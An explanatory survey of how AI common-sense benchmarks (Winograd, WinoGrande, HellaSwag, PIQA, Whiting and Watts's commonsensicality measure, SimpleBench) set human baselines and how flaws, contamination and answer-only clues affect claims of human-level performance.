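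WinoGrande didn't stay hard for long, and by 2021 a model with still more training on related tasks had reached about 91%. In *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025), Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues tested general-purpose models with only three examples in the instructions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94.7%, slightly above the human score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.6% with very little time to reason, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 83.5% with its reasoning mode off, so those two scores probably understate what the models could do.

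Ojastu and colleagues also found that 89 of the 1,767 questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. A perfect system that matched the answer key on half of those would score about 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave about 94 answers that differed from the key. If it also matched the key on half of the flawed questions, about 50 of those answers were real mistakes.

The strongest models of late 2026 do not appear to have public scores, but they are much more capable in general and would probably do at least as well. AI has reached the average human score, and the benchmark is close to saturation, the point at which it no longer separates the best systems. A Winograd score still has some practical importance because one forecasting question about general AI includes it among its conditions.

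### The designers' verdict

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* accepts that machines have largely beaten the test but denies that this shows they have common sense. Two of its five authors, Davis and Morgenstern, had designed the test with Levesque. The others are Kocijan; Thomas Lukasiewicz, who had worked with Kocijan on the 2019 system; and Gary Marcus, who had written with Davis about the "long tail" of common sense.

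They write that the challenge had three goals: to use problems that are easy for people and obviously about common sense, to be easy to mark, and to test common-sense reasoning adequately. In their view it met the first two goals but not the third. They had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine would have to as well. They now call this a mistake, and say there is little evidence that language models can do common-sense reasoning "consistently well".

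Some of the flaws were in the questions. Other researchers had found that 37 of the 273 were easy to answer from word associations. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs much more often than trees. The designers had also published the schemas online, although they had assumed in 2012 that the answers would not be on the web. One large collection of training text contains 58% of the schemas.

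Other objections would apply even to perfect questions. The schemas cover only a small part of common sense, with almost nothing, for example, about what one person believes about another's beliefs or about practical crafts such as knitting. A model trained specifically on pronouns may also be unable to use the same knowledge for anything else. In 2022, models that chose the right answer often could not pick the right explanation for it.

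### A flawed test or a moved standard

A sceptic might say that the designers raised the standard once machines had met it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) makes this charge about AI in general. It cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argued that when machines master an ability once thought uniquely human, people start to see it as merely mechanical. Chess, for instance, mattered much less in discussions of intelligence after a computer beat the world champion.

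The charge is partly justified here. In 2012 the designers said that behaviour was what mattered and that statistical methods were welcome to succeed. Ten years later, two of them discounted the result, partly on the grounds that machines might be using a different method. Charles Ortiz, who helped to organise the 2016 competition, told IEEE Spectrum that year that a convincing win would demonstrate a significant amount of the common-sense knowledge people use in daily life. However, the 2012 paper also says that a system using statistics alone, with no knowledge of the world, would go against the spirit of the test, which gave the designers some grounds for their later objection.

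However, other people did not move the standard, because they had never accepted it. They had made the main objection before any machine passed. In February 2011, Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for one narrow problem and no progress on understanding. In 2013, several researchers, including Ortiz, suggested that systems should have to explain their answers. At a 2015 workshop, the computer scientist Dan Weld warned that researchers would find ways to game any narrow test.

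The designers changed their minds about the test after AI systems beat it, and they say so openly. That can be fair, just as a teacher who discovers that an exam was badly written is right to discount the marks, even if she was happy with the exam beforehand. But the designers need evidence of a flaw besides the high scores, because otherwise no system could ever pass a test to their satisfaction.

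New questions could provide that evidence. If the test was flawed, a model that passes should do much worse on the same problems rewritten in ways that make little difference to people. If its score holds up on rewritten and newly composed schemas, the model can probably do what the test was meant to measure.

### Results on rewritten schemas

Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, tried this by rewriting WinoGrande questions so that the blank comes at the end. One WinoGrande question, for example, involves a door that opened louder than a window because "the _ had less grease on its hinges". A rewritten version might say that there was less grease on the hinges of the _. They did the same with 100 of the original Winograd questions and 100 from the WinoGrande test, whose answers are not public. These are the average scores of the eighteen models they tested on both sets,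 with 50% as the chance level:

| Questions | Original wording | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 original Winograd questions | 82% | 58% |
| 100 WinoGrande test questions | 68% | 59% |

The drop in either row is hard to interpret by itself because the scoring method changed along with the wording. For the original sentences, the researchers compared the probabilities of the words that followed each possible answer. In the rewritten sentences, nothing follows the answer, so they compared the probabilities of the answers themselves, and a model could choose the wrong answer just because it is a more common word. They also report no human scores on the rewritten questions.

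The comparison between the rows is more informative, since the scoring changed in the same way for both. Models did much better on the famous questions than on the obscure ones, and rewriting eliminated that advantage. The models had probably memorised some of the famous questions or learned patterns specific to their wording. This supports the view that the original test was flawed, at least for these models. However, all eighteen were openly available, dated from 2022 to 2024, and were much weaker than the best current systems.

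The results from Estonia suggest the opposite for stronger models. Ojastu and colleagues had translators rewrite the whole WinoGrande test in Estonian, repair the faulty questions and replace unfamiliar references, for example by changing a cactus in the desert to a juniper on an island. Five leading commercial models averaged 88.2% in English and 87.8% in Estonian. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 93.7% in Estonian, while two people who answered the same questions scored 95% and 92%.

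The test is imperfect because repairing the faulty questions probably raised the Estonian scores a little, and the underlying situations were mostly the same. Still, a model that relied on accidental patterns in the English wording should have lost much more. Four mid-sized and large open models did lose more, with their average falling from 80.3% to 74.8%, but some of that drop may be due to their weaker Estonian.

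Models have done less well by a worst-case standard. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked 200 of the original Winograd questions and removed five bad ones, so that any remaining errors would come from the model. Most of the leading models of January 2025 still failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it got full of ink". "It" refers to the coffee, but pens are what is normally full of ink. The mistake looks like the kind of word association that the designers had tried to rule out, although some people who read quickly would probably make it too.

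These results suggest that the designers were right about the systems that first beat their test, and that the best models since 2025 really can work out what most pronouns refer to. The main objection now to treating the newer models' scores as evidence of common sense is that the test is too narrow, and even a perfect score would not show otherwise.

Kocijan and colleagues suggested harder tasks in 2022, such as answering open-ended questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now do both routinely. But Kocijan and colleagues didn't set a pass mark, so nobody can say whether current models have met the standard.

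## HellaSwag and the setting of a human score

The Winograd Schema Challenge set machines the goal of scoring about as well as people but gave no exact figure. Most later benchmarks come with a precise human score. HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of what is likely to happen next in an everyday situation, has a human score of 95.6%. A developer whose model scores higher can announce that it has reached human level. But the human score depends on people's common sense and also on which questions the researchers kept and how they combined people's answers.

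### Making the questions

HellaSwag replaced an easier test, *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), which took captions from videos and offered four possible next sentences for each. One was the real next caption, and a language model had written the other three. People scored 88%, and guessing would give 25%. Google's language model BERT soon reached over 86%, mostly by learning to recognise the style of machine-written text. It still scored 74.8% when researchers hid the first caption and showed it only the endings, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words within each ending.

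Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, tried again with a better machine writer and a stricter filter:

1. They collected captions from ActivityNet, a set of described videos, and passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. The text that really came next was the correct ending.
2. GPT, OpenAI's first language model of that name, wrote a large supply of false endings.
3. They trained BERT on 80% of the questions to tell real endings from false ones, then tested it on the other 20%. Where BERT spotted a false ending easily, they substituted another. They repeated this with new random splits until BERT's accuracy stopped falling.
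4. Paid online workers saw each real ending among five false ones. The researchers kept the three false endings that workers found least convincing and replaced the other two, in several rounds.

The third step, adversarial filtering, selects the questions that a particular model gets wrong. By itself it would also select questions that nobody can answer, because some machine-written endings are perfectly sensible. The fourth step is meant to remove those questions.

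In one of the resulting questions, a man in a blue shirt takes out a sharpening stone, puts a little lubricant on it, picks up a knife and explains how to sharpen it. The endings, slightly simplified, are:

- He uses a sharpener to smooth out the stone with the knife.
- He shows how to cut the bottom with the knife and where to put a tube.
- He bends down, grabs the knife and removes the appliance.
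- He stops sharpening and slices some paper to show how sharp the knife is.

The last ending is correct. BERT chose the first with almost complete confidence, although that ending has the knife smoothing the stone. Even after training on HellaSwag questions, BERT scored only 47.3% on the test.

### Where 95.6% comes from

Five workers answered each of 400 questions, half of them caption questions and half how-to questions. Their majority vote was right on 94.0% of the caption questions and 96.5% of the how-to questions. Caption questions make up about 35% of the full test, so the overall human score is 0.35 × 94.0 + 0.65 × 96.5 = 95.6%. With only 400 questions, chance could easily move that score by two points either way.

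Selecting the questions had a much larger effect. On the caption questions, people scored 60% before the workers' checks and 94% after. The researchers kept the 25,000 caption questions and 45,000 how-to questions on which workers' choices best matched the real ending. They also stopped using workers who tended to prefer machine-written endings.

The human score of 95.6% was measured on questions chosen because people agree about them. Most of this selection was sensible, since a question with two good endings doesn't test anything. Adversarial filtering had meanwhile lowered BERT's score, so the 48-point gap between people and BERT was partly a result of how the dataset was built. The gap was always likely to be smaller for a model that makes different mistakes from BERT's.

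The majority vote raised the human score further. Suppose each of the five workers has the same probability p of answering correctly, and that their mistakes are independent. The probability that at least three of them are right is

10p<sup>3</sup> − 15p<sup>4</sup> + 6p<sup>5</sup>

At p = 0.82 this gives 95.6%, so people who each get 18% of the questions wrong could, as a group, produce HellaSwag's human score.

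People often make the same mistakes, because a confusing question misleads many of them at once. If 4.3% of the questions mislead everyone, and each person gets 95% of the rest right, the vote scores 95.6% but the average person scores 91%. If everyone makes exactly the same mistakes, voting makes no difference. The typical worker's score was probably in the 80s or low 90s, but Zellers and colleagues did not publish it.

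*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) measured the effect of majority voting in content moderation by comparing the majority vote of three reviewers with the decision of a single reviewer in two policy areas. It reports that voting raised F1, a score that penalises both missed violations and false alarms, by 3.4 and 2.7 points.

Other common-sense benchmarks from the same period set their human scores in similar but not identical ways. CommonsenseQA (Talmor and colleagues, 2019) has five-choice questions about how everyday concepts relate. PIQA (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) tests physical knowledge, such as whether to make an outdoor pillow by blowing into a tin can or a trash bag. SocialIQA (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) covers social situations, such as what Alex will want to do after spilling food on the floor.

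| Benchmark | Who set the human score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | majority vote of five workers, 400 questions | 95.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | majority vote of five workers, 100 questions | 88.9% |
| PIQA | majority vote of pre-screened workers | 94.9% |
| Social IQa | three workers, two sets of 900 questions | 87% and 84% |

PIQA required workers to score at least 90% on a qualifying task, and it removed questions on which agreement was low, often because the questions required expert knowledge of something like woodworking. Social IQa discarded any question without a majority answer, but it is not clear whether its human scores are votes or averages. A model that scored 90% would be above human level on two of these benchmarks and below it on the other two, partly because of how researchers collected the human scores.

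Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found a similar inconsistency in SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. The best systems had beaten the human score on six of them. But on one task people had answered only 3% of the questions that the systems answered, and pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. The lowest-paid workers set the human score for a test of reading with common sense, and it's hard to know how much attention they gave the questions at that rate.

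### When models reached it

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, gave GPT-4's HellaSwag score as 95.3%, with ten solved examples in the prompt. That is 0.3 points below the human score, a difference within the margin of error. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 85.5%.

GPT-4 therefore scored about the same as a vote of five people. If the typical individual scored in the 80s, GPT-3.5 may already have matched one person, and the date when AI reached "human level" depends on which comparison is used.

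Either date was less than four years after the test's release, earlier than Zellers and colleagues might have expected. In 2019 they extrapolated that reaching the human score would take a billion hours on a single graphics processor, or more than 100,000 years, without better algorithms or hardware. Both improved, and developers ran thousands of processors at once.

### Choosing an ending without the question

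*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025), first titled *What the HellaSwag?*, examined what a high score means. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 questions in the public validation set. On a sample of its judgements, human annotators agreed with the model about as often as they agreed with each other.

Gemini flagged language errors in 31% of the openings and 24% of the correct endings. In 8% of questions more than one ending was correct, and in 1.1% the answer key was wrong. In 85% of questions at least one false ending was absurd enough to reject without reading the question, such as advice to use "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" car seats.

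The researchers then removed the questions and gave ten models only the endings. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. All ten models chose the correct ending for 18% of the questions, which would almost never happen by guessing. Qwen 2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scored about 92% with the questions and 70% without.

Zellers and colleagues had found this fault in SWAG and built HellaSwag to remove it. Adversarial filtering removed the clues that BERT could use, but it could not remove those that only a better model could use. Most models made since can distinguish GPT's clumsy 2018 prose from human writing.

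The 68% figure overstates the problem somewhat. It includes choices that were wrong both times, and eight of the ten models were very small, with under two billion parameters. Qwen also gained 22 points from seeing the questions, so it was using them. Rejecting an absurd sentence takes a little common sense too, though not the ability to predict what happens next. A comparison with people who saw only the endings would help, because they would probably also beat guessing.

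Contamination is another possible explanation for high scores. HellaSwag's official test answers are private, but the validation questions that most developers use are public, and so are the WikiHow articles that many correct endings came from. A model could have been trained on those endings even if the benchmark was not in its training data.

Chizhov and colleagues doubt that this explains their own results. Models often gave the same wrong answer with and without the question, which a model that had memorised the answer key would not do. They also found that a question's similarity to text in HellaSwag's public training set made no difference to whether a model changed its answer. They could not rule out contamination in commercial models with secret training data, whose developers are the most likely to claim human-level performance.

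Davis's 2023 survey, cited by Chizhov and colleagues, found widespread quality problems in common-sense benchmarks, so HellaSwag's flaws are not a sign of unusual carelessness. It is difficult to write tens of thousands of questions that have obvious answers for people but contain no clues a machine could exploit.

### Better human baselines

Several recent papers recommend ways to collect human scores that would avoid the worst of these problems. For *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) recruited 117 people to answer 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks. On average, individual answers matched the official key only 69.7% of the time. For Social IQa the figure was 68%, well below the 84% and 87% that its creators reported.

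The comparison is rough, because participants rated each option on a sliding scale instead of choosing one, and 30 questions is a small sample. Ying and colleagues also picked benchmarks on subjective matters such as humour and morality. Still, they make a good case for their main recommendations, which are to collect answers from enough people and to publish the distribution of those answers, since a majority vote discards it.

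*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a 2025 standard for reporting tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but its rules on human scores would suit common-sense benchmarks equally well. It asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited and what resources they had. Developers must also justify using a human score that is neither an average nor the same statistic as the model's. HellaSwag's human score would need such a justification, because it pools five people's answers, while a model's score usually comes from one answer per question. One could instead let five copies of the model vote, or compare the model with the average person.

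Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) go further in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, and their approach would be a great improvement. They propose testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, with the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system, and reporting the percentage of people the system outperforms. They also want private questions and an independent auditor.

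Current practice falls far short of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and language. Only 49 gave any human baseline, and just one of those stated a time limit for the people who took the test.

### Ranking models and passing them

A flawed test can still be useful for comparing models. Chizhov and colleagues concede that HellaSwag scores are somewhat informative, since the intended ending is still the best one in the great majority of questions, and that the scores may help to rank models when combined with other benchmarks. If absurd endings raise every model's score equally, the better model still scores higher.

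The defence is reasonable for a developer comparing this month's model with last month's, but it is weaker near the top of the scale. GPT-4 missed 4.7% of the questions, and a larger share of the questions have more than one correct ending, so small differences between the best models could be due to the answer key. The ranking also may not carry over to other tasks, as Gevers and Daelemans found.

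A threshold for human-level common sense requires scores that are meaningful beyond ranking models and comparable between humans and machines. Test flaws that cancel out when two models are compared don't cancel out when a model is compared with a person. If correct endings tend to be longer, for example, a model may use that pattern to choose answers, while a person may not notice it.

Researchers nonetheless use such scores as pass marks. "A Definition of AGI", by Hendrycks and colleagues, gives 2% of its total score to common sense. A system earns the full 2% if it scores above 85% on PIQA and above 80% on a set of questions about everyday morality, without search or other tools. Otherwise it earns nothing. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both passed, with total scores of 27% and 57%. On this measure, machines had common sense by 2023, two years before Hinton's deadline, and none of GPT-5's remaining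 shortfall was in common sense.

The 85% pass mark might be quite close to the score of one ordinary person, although it is well below PIQA's human score of 94.9%. The human score is a majority vote. If three people voted and their mistakes were independent, each would need to get only about 86% right to produce it. Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain why they chose 85%, so the closeness may be accidental.

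PIQA itself is the bigger weakness. When Chizhov and colleagues ran their checks on it, Gemma 3, a fairly small Google model with 12 billion parameters, scored 86.4%, enough to pass. Without seeing the questions, it scored 77.1%. Guessing gives 50%, so most of its gain over chance came from comparing the two answers with each other. A model that passes at 85% may have a good deal of physical common sense, but it may also have much less than a person.

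Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate this kind of problem. They usually treat the datasets as necessary but not sufficient, and invite people to test the underlying ability by the best means available at the time. That makes the definition more durable, but it also makes the published 2% depend partly on the grader's judgement. Aguilera Briones rates the definition highly for precisely naming its comparison group, well-educated adults. Burnell and colleagues list it among earlier efforts that lack robust comparisons with people. Both assessments seem fair, since the definition clearly specifies whom the machine should match, but its common-sense pass marks do not come from testing those adults.

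The weight is also open to question. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights let a system with no long-term memory make up for it with speed. Common sense counts for so little that a system with none could in theory still score 98%. In practice it would probably lose marks elsewhere too, such as in the reading section, where a score above 85% on WinoGrande counts as strong evidence of proficiency.

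## Common sense measured as agreement between people

Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts, social scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, developed a way to measure common sense without an answer key, which HellaSwag and similar benchmarks rely on. Their 2024 paper, *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, treats a claim as common sense to the extent that people agree about it and know that they agree.

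Whiting and Watts count everyone's opinion equally when they measure common sense, which avoids a circular definition. Their lab explains the problem in *How “Common” is Common Sense?* People usually define common sense as what all sensible people know, but the main evidence that someone is sensible is that they have common sense.

### Two questions about 4,407 claims

Whiting and Watts collected 4,407 claims. People wrote about a third of them for the study, and another 1,278 came from two databases built for AI research. The rest came from news articles, American campaign emails and books of aphorisms. The claims range from "A ball is round" to the claim that a particular politician will be an effective leader. Whiting and Watts regard each one only as a candidate for common sense, meaning that someone had thought it obvious or at least plausible enough to persuade others.

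Each of 2,046 online workers, nearly all in the United States, rated 50 randomly chosen claims in September 2022, for a total of 102,300 ratings, or about 23 per claim. The main questions about each claim were whether the worker agreed with it and whether they thought most people would.

Let s be the share of raters who agree with a claim. The claim's consensus, c, measures how far opinion is from an even split:

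c = 2 × |s − 0.5|

This is 0 when exactly half of the raters agree and 1 when they all agree or all disagree, so a claim that everyone rejects counts as much as one that everyone accepts. The claim's awareness, a, is the share of raters who correctly predict the majority's answer. Its overall score, which Whiting and Watts call commonsensicality, is

m = √(c × a)

A person's score has the same form, M = √(C × A). C is the share of the person's 50 claims on which their opinion matches the majority's, and A is the share on which they correctly predict the majority's opinion.

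Suppose five people rate the claim that cats don't want to get wet:

| Person | Agrees? | Thinks most people agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | yes |
| Chloe | yes | yes |
| Dev | yes | no |
| Ella | no | yes |

Four of the five agree, so s = 0.8 and c = 0.6. Four also predict the majority correctly, so a = 0.8. The claim's score is therefore √(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.69. If Dev switched to disagreeing, c would fall to 0.2 and the score to 0.40.

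Ella disagrees with the majority on this claim but correctly predicts the majority's view, so the claim lowers her C and raises her A. If she agrees with the majority on 40 of her 50 claims and correctly predicts its view on 45, her C is 0.8, her A is 0.9, and her score is √(0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.85.

One weakness of the personal score is that it gives every claim equal weight. Only 12 of 21 raters agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", yet disagreeing with it lowers a person's score as much as denying that a ball is round. If two of those 12 had answered differently, most raters would have disagreed with the claim. Even if 57% of all Americans agreed with it, a new sample of 21 would have a majority against it about a quarter of the time.

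### What people agree on

Plainly worded claims about physical reality scored highest. Liu (2024) adds, in reading-group slides titled *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, that claims about technology, natural science and geography scored higher than claims about philosophy, social science and religion. According to Whiting and Watts's lab, people systematically overestimated how many others shared religious beliefs but judged agreement on technical topics almost perfectly.

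People's scores varied less than claims' scores. Age, gender, education, income and politics had little effect on people's scores, but social perceptiveness predicted them better. Whiting and Watts measured it by showing people photographs of eyes and asking them to choose the word that best describes what the person is feeling. People who did well on a short test of careful reasoning also tended to have higher scores.

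Whiting and Watts then asked how many beliefs a large group shares. They call this pq common sense, where a fraction p of the people all give the same answers on a fraction q of the claims. Each person had rated only about 1% of the claims, so a statistical model predicted the missing answers. In a selection of 50 claims, only about 8% of people all agreed with one another on a quarter of the claims, and almost nobody did on half. Liu notes that even these figures are probably too high, partly because the model tended to overestimate agreement.

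Much of this disagreement is a result of arithmetic. If 80% of people hold the majority view on each of 12 unrelated claims, only 0.8<sup>12</sup>, or about 7%, hold it on all 12. At 95% agreement per claim, the figure would be 54%. The result therefore depends heavily on which claims are in the set, and a set with so many aphorisms and political messages was likely to divide people. It does not show that people disagree about basic physical facts, such as whether dropped glasses break.

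Defining full human-level common sense as the set of things everyone knows is a problem because that set may be much smaller than the person writing the test thinks.

### Human level as a distribution

Whiting and Watts's method gives each person a score, whereas HellaSwag has a single human score. "Human level" under their method is therefore a distribution, and a model can only be ranked within it. The median participant scored 79.4%. Some people score much lower on such tests, including a Taipei Times columnist (2024) who got 53 out of 100 on a public version.

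A threshold then has to specify a percentile. Half of all people are below the median, and most of them have ordinary common sense, so a lower percentile, perhaps the 10th, might be more appropriate for testing whether a machine has as much common sense as ordinary adults. An employer who wanted a machine to match a typical worker would have more reason to use the median.

The percentiles are also imprecise, because with only 50 claims, chance alone can easily move a person's score by five or six points. This spreads people's scores out and makes a model's percentile closer to 50 than it would be on a longer test. If everyone rated 500 claims, a model slightly above the median would probably beat more people, and one slightly below it would probably beat fewer.

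### Thirty-five language models

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 35 models the same two questions. Ten were commercial, including several versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and GPT-5, and 25 were open-weight. The smallest had 80 million parameters and the largest open-weight model had 180 billion.

The researchers asked each question in a separate chat and told the model to start with "yes" or "no". Where possible, they recorded the probability of each answer. Otherwise they repeated the question, 48 times for GPT-5, and counted the replies. To treat the model as an individual, they used its more probable answer. They then compared it with each participant on the 50 claims that person had rated, and counted how many people it beat.

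Of the 35 models, 25 fell below the human median. The best, an open model called Mixtral-8x22B from the company Mistral AI, scored higher than 64.5% of people. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Release | Own opinion matches majority | Predicts majority correctly | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | April 2024 | 80.7 | 84.0 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4 (later version) | April 2024 | 78.0 | 83.3 | 80.6 |
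| Flan-T5-XXL | October 2022 | 79.9 | 80.9 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.9 | 79.6 | 75.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 73.4 | 77.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 72.5 | 77.9 | 75.2 |

Flan-T5-XXL, a small model by current standards, scored higher on commonsensicality than GPT-5, which is far more capable at almost everything else. Within the same family, larger models tended to score higher, by about 8.6 points for each tenfold increase in size. But among the 24 models rated on LMArena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers, Nguyen and colleagues found no significant correlation between rating and commonsensicality.

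The two middle columns contain a possible explanation. GPT-5 predicted the majority's opinion almost 80% of the time, which is probably close to a typical participant's rate, since most people's two scores were similar. It lost more points for its own opinions, so it seems to predict roughly what people think but agree with them less often.

Some of this disagreement may be pedantry. Nguyen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain its answers to several claims on which its replies varied. When it rejected the claim that people open a window when they feel hot, its explanation was that some people use fans or air conditioning instead. That is true, but most people would take the claim to be about what people often do. Understanding what someone means by a loose generalisation is arguably part of common sense, so the lost points may not be entirely unfair, but they don't show that GPT-4o lacks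 knowledge about windows.

Whether a model reaches the human median could also depend on a few sentences in its instructions. When the researchers told GPT-4o that it was an independent participant in an academic survey and should ignore what they might want to hear, its score rose from 75.2% to 81.3%, moving from below the human median to above it. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 also improved slightly, but GPT-3.5 fell from 76.8% to 63.7%. GPT-5 did not take this version of the test.

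People had a small advantage because their own answers helped determine the majority. Nguyen and colleagues checked this by giving each model a vote too. The models' scores rose by one to two points, which would put only one more model, an earlier version of GPT-4, above the median.

GPT-5 is the newest model in the study, and there appear to be no published scores for the leading models of late 2026. Those models would not necessarily score higher. GPT-5 scored about five points below the April 2024 version of GPT-4, and greater capability may not make a model's answers more likely to match the opinions of American online workers.

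### Models as simulated populations

Nguyen and colleagues also treated each model as a whole population. If a model answered "yes" to a claim with a probability of 70%, they imagined a society in which 70% of people agreed with it. This let them score each claim in the simulated society and compare that score with the claim's score among real people.

For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that experience is imperative to run a country, and 21 of the 22 thought most others would agree, so the claim scored 83%. In GPT-3.5's simulated society, 95% agreed but only 40% expected most others to, so the same claim scored 60%.

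Across all the claims, the highest correlation between a simulated society and the real participants was 0.43, for the open model Falcon-180B. For GPT-4o it was 0.13. When the researchers split the human participants randomly into two halves, the halves' scores had a correlation of 0.60.

These numbers probably understate the models' shortfall. Each half of the human sample had only about a dozen raters per claim, so chance lowers the correlation between the halves. But the researchers compared the models with the full sample, which is less noisy. By the usual statistical correction, a simulation that matched the population perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.87 with the full sample.

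Models do poorly partly because many are almost certain of their answers, so their simulated societies are nearly unanimous on questions that divide real people. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the later stages of training, in which developers reward preferred answers, reduce the variety of a model's responses. The lack of variety matters if someone wants to use a model in place of a survey. It is less relevant to whether the model has an individual's common sense, since no individual holds the full range of public opinion either.

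### Agreement is not correctness

One objection to this method is that the majority can be wrong. If most people believed that lightning never strikes the same place twice, the method would count that belief as common sense and penalise a model that correctly rejected it. Suppose a model judged every claim correctly and predicted public opinion perfectly, but the majority was wrong about 10% of the claims. Its judgements would match the majority's on 90% of the claims, so it would score √(0.9 × 1) ≈ 95%, while a model that predicted public opinion equally well but shared all the majority's mistakes would score 100%.

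Nguyen and colleagues reply that most of these claims have no correct answer. They cite Ying and colleagues' finding that people often disagree with benchmarks' official answers. A model that scores well may simply agree with the benchmark's designer, and there is no obvious reason to prefer the designer's opinion to that of a couple of thousand people. They also draw on a tradition in sociology that regards common sense as the beliefs members of a community share and rely on in dealing with one another.

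This reply works well for manners, proverbs and other social matters, but it is much weaker for physical claims, because a glass will break on concrete whatever people believe. Raters classed 1,602 of the claims as matters of fact, meaning that they could be shown to be correct or incorrect. GPT-5 scored only 77.8% on these. It may have lost some points by making mistakes, some by avoiding popular errors, and some by reading the claims too literally. The published scores do not separate these possibilities, but experts could by checking the factual claims on which GPT-5 and the majority disagreed.

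The objection applies only to the agreement half of the score. The other half tests whether a model can predict what most people think, so the majority's opinion is the correct answer even if the majority is wrong about the world. A machine that works with people needs to know their mistaken beliefs as well as their true ones, because they will act on both. A threshold for common sense could therefore use the prediction score for social knowledge and a separate test with verified answers for physical knowledge. Combining agreement and prediction into one number makes it hard to tell whether a model doesn't understand people or disagrees with them.

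### Whose agreement counts

The method also makes the threshold depend on the population. Suppose 70% of people in one country agree with a claim and 70% in another disagree. Consensus is a moderate 0.4 in both countries. A model that agrees with the claim, and expects others to agree, gets full credit in the first country and none in the second. If a researcher pools equal numbers of people from both countries, consensus falls to zero and the claim no longer counts as common sense.

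The human median here is the median of American online workers in 2022. Their average age was 44, about 62% had at least a four-year college degree, and there were nearly twice as many Democrats as Republicans. Demographics had little effect on scores within this group, but almost everyone was American, so this doesn't show that nationality would have little effect. The date also matters, because people might now judge quite differently the claim that a low covid positivity rate should allow restrictions to be loosened. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how GPT-4o would rank even among American college students.

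Everyday norms vary between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) uses a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 kinds of behaviour were in each of ten situations. Models tended to underestimate the differences between societies. The samples were mostly students, so they may not represent each country's population well. Still, a model that applies the same norms everywhere could score well when compared with the majority view in the United States and badly when compared with majority views elsewhere.

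Even physical common sense varies between people. Objects fall the same way everywhere, but what people know about objects depends on which ones they use. For *Global PIQA* (Chang and Arnett, 2025), 335 researchers from 65 countries wrote physical common-sense questions in 116 language varieties. Some questions were translations of a common set, and more than half of the others involved local culture.

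Benchmarks with an answer key have the same problem, although it is easier to overlook. The key contains somebody's assumptions about everyday life, even if nobody has stated whose. *Susu Box or Piggy Bank* (2024) adapted questions from CommonsenseQA, Social IQa and PIQA for annotators in Ghana and the United States. A question about coins, for instance, mentioned pesewas in the Ghanaian version and pennies in the American one.

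Whiting and Watts's approach at least makes the choice of population explicit, and researchers could calculate a separate median for each country. A student poster by Cao and Kim (2024) describes work to offer the test platform in ten languages. Translation alone would not make comparisons between countries fair, because many of the existing claims come from American campaign emails.

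## Simple questions that strong models get wrong

One absurd answer barely changes a model's score on Whiting and Watts's measure, but people often judge machines more harshly in everyday use. If a chatbot that writes working software gives advice that a ten-year-old would laugh at, many users conclude that it has no common sense, whatever its average score. They are applying the strictest form of the worst-case standard, under which one elementary failure counts against the system.

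### SimpleBench

Philip, who runs the YouTube channel AI Explained, built the SimpleBench benchmark from questions of this sort. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* describes questions about space and time, social situations, and tricks of wording, on which people with a high-school education do better than the best models. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page lists 213 questions with six options each, so guessing would score about 17%. Freethink reports that most of the questions are private to stop models from memorising the answers.

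One of the public questions, reproduced on Hugging Face's *Simple Bench Public* page, is about ice cubes in a frying pan. Someone puts in four at the start of the first minute, five at the start of the second, some more at the start of the third, and none in the fourth. They put in an average of five a minute while the pan is frying a crispy egg. How many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute? The answer is none, because a pan hot enough to fry an egg melts ice. The numbers can distract from this, because they can be used to calculate that 20 cubes went in over the four minutes, 11 of them at the start of the third.

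OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 17.8% on SimpleBench, hardly better than guessing. Its successor o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, reached 41.7%. By November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 76.4%, and a year later the top model was Anthropic's Claude Fable, with 81.9%. The newest models of late 2026 do not appear to have public scores yet.

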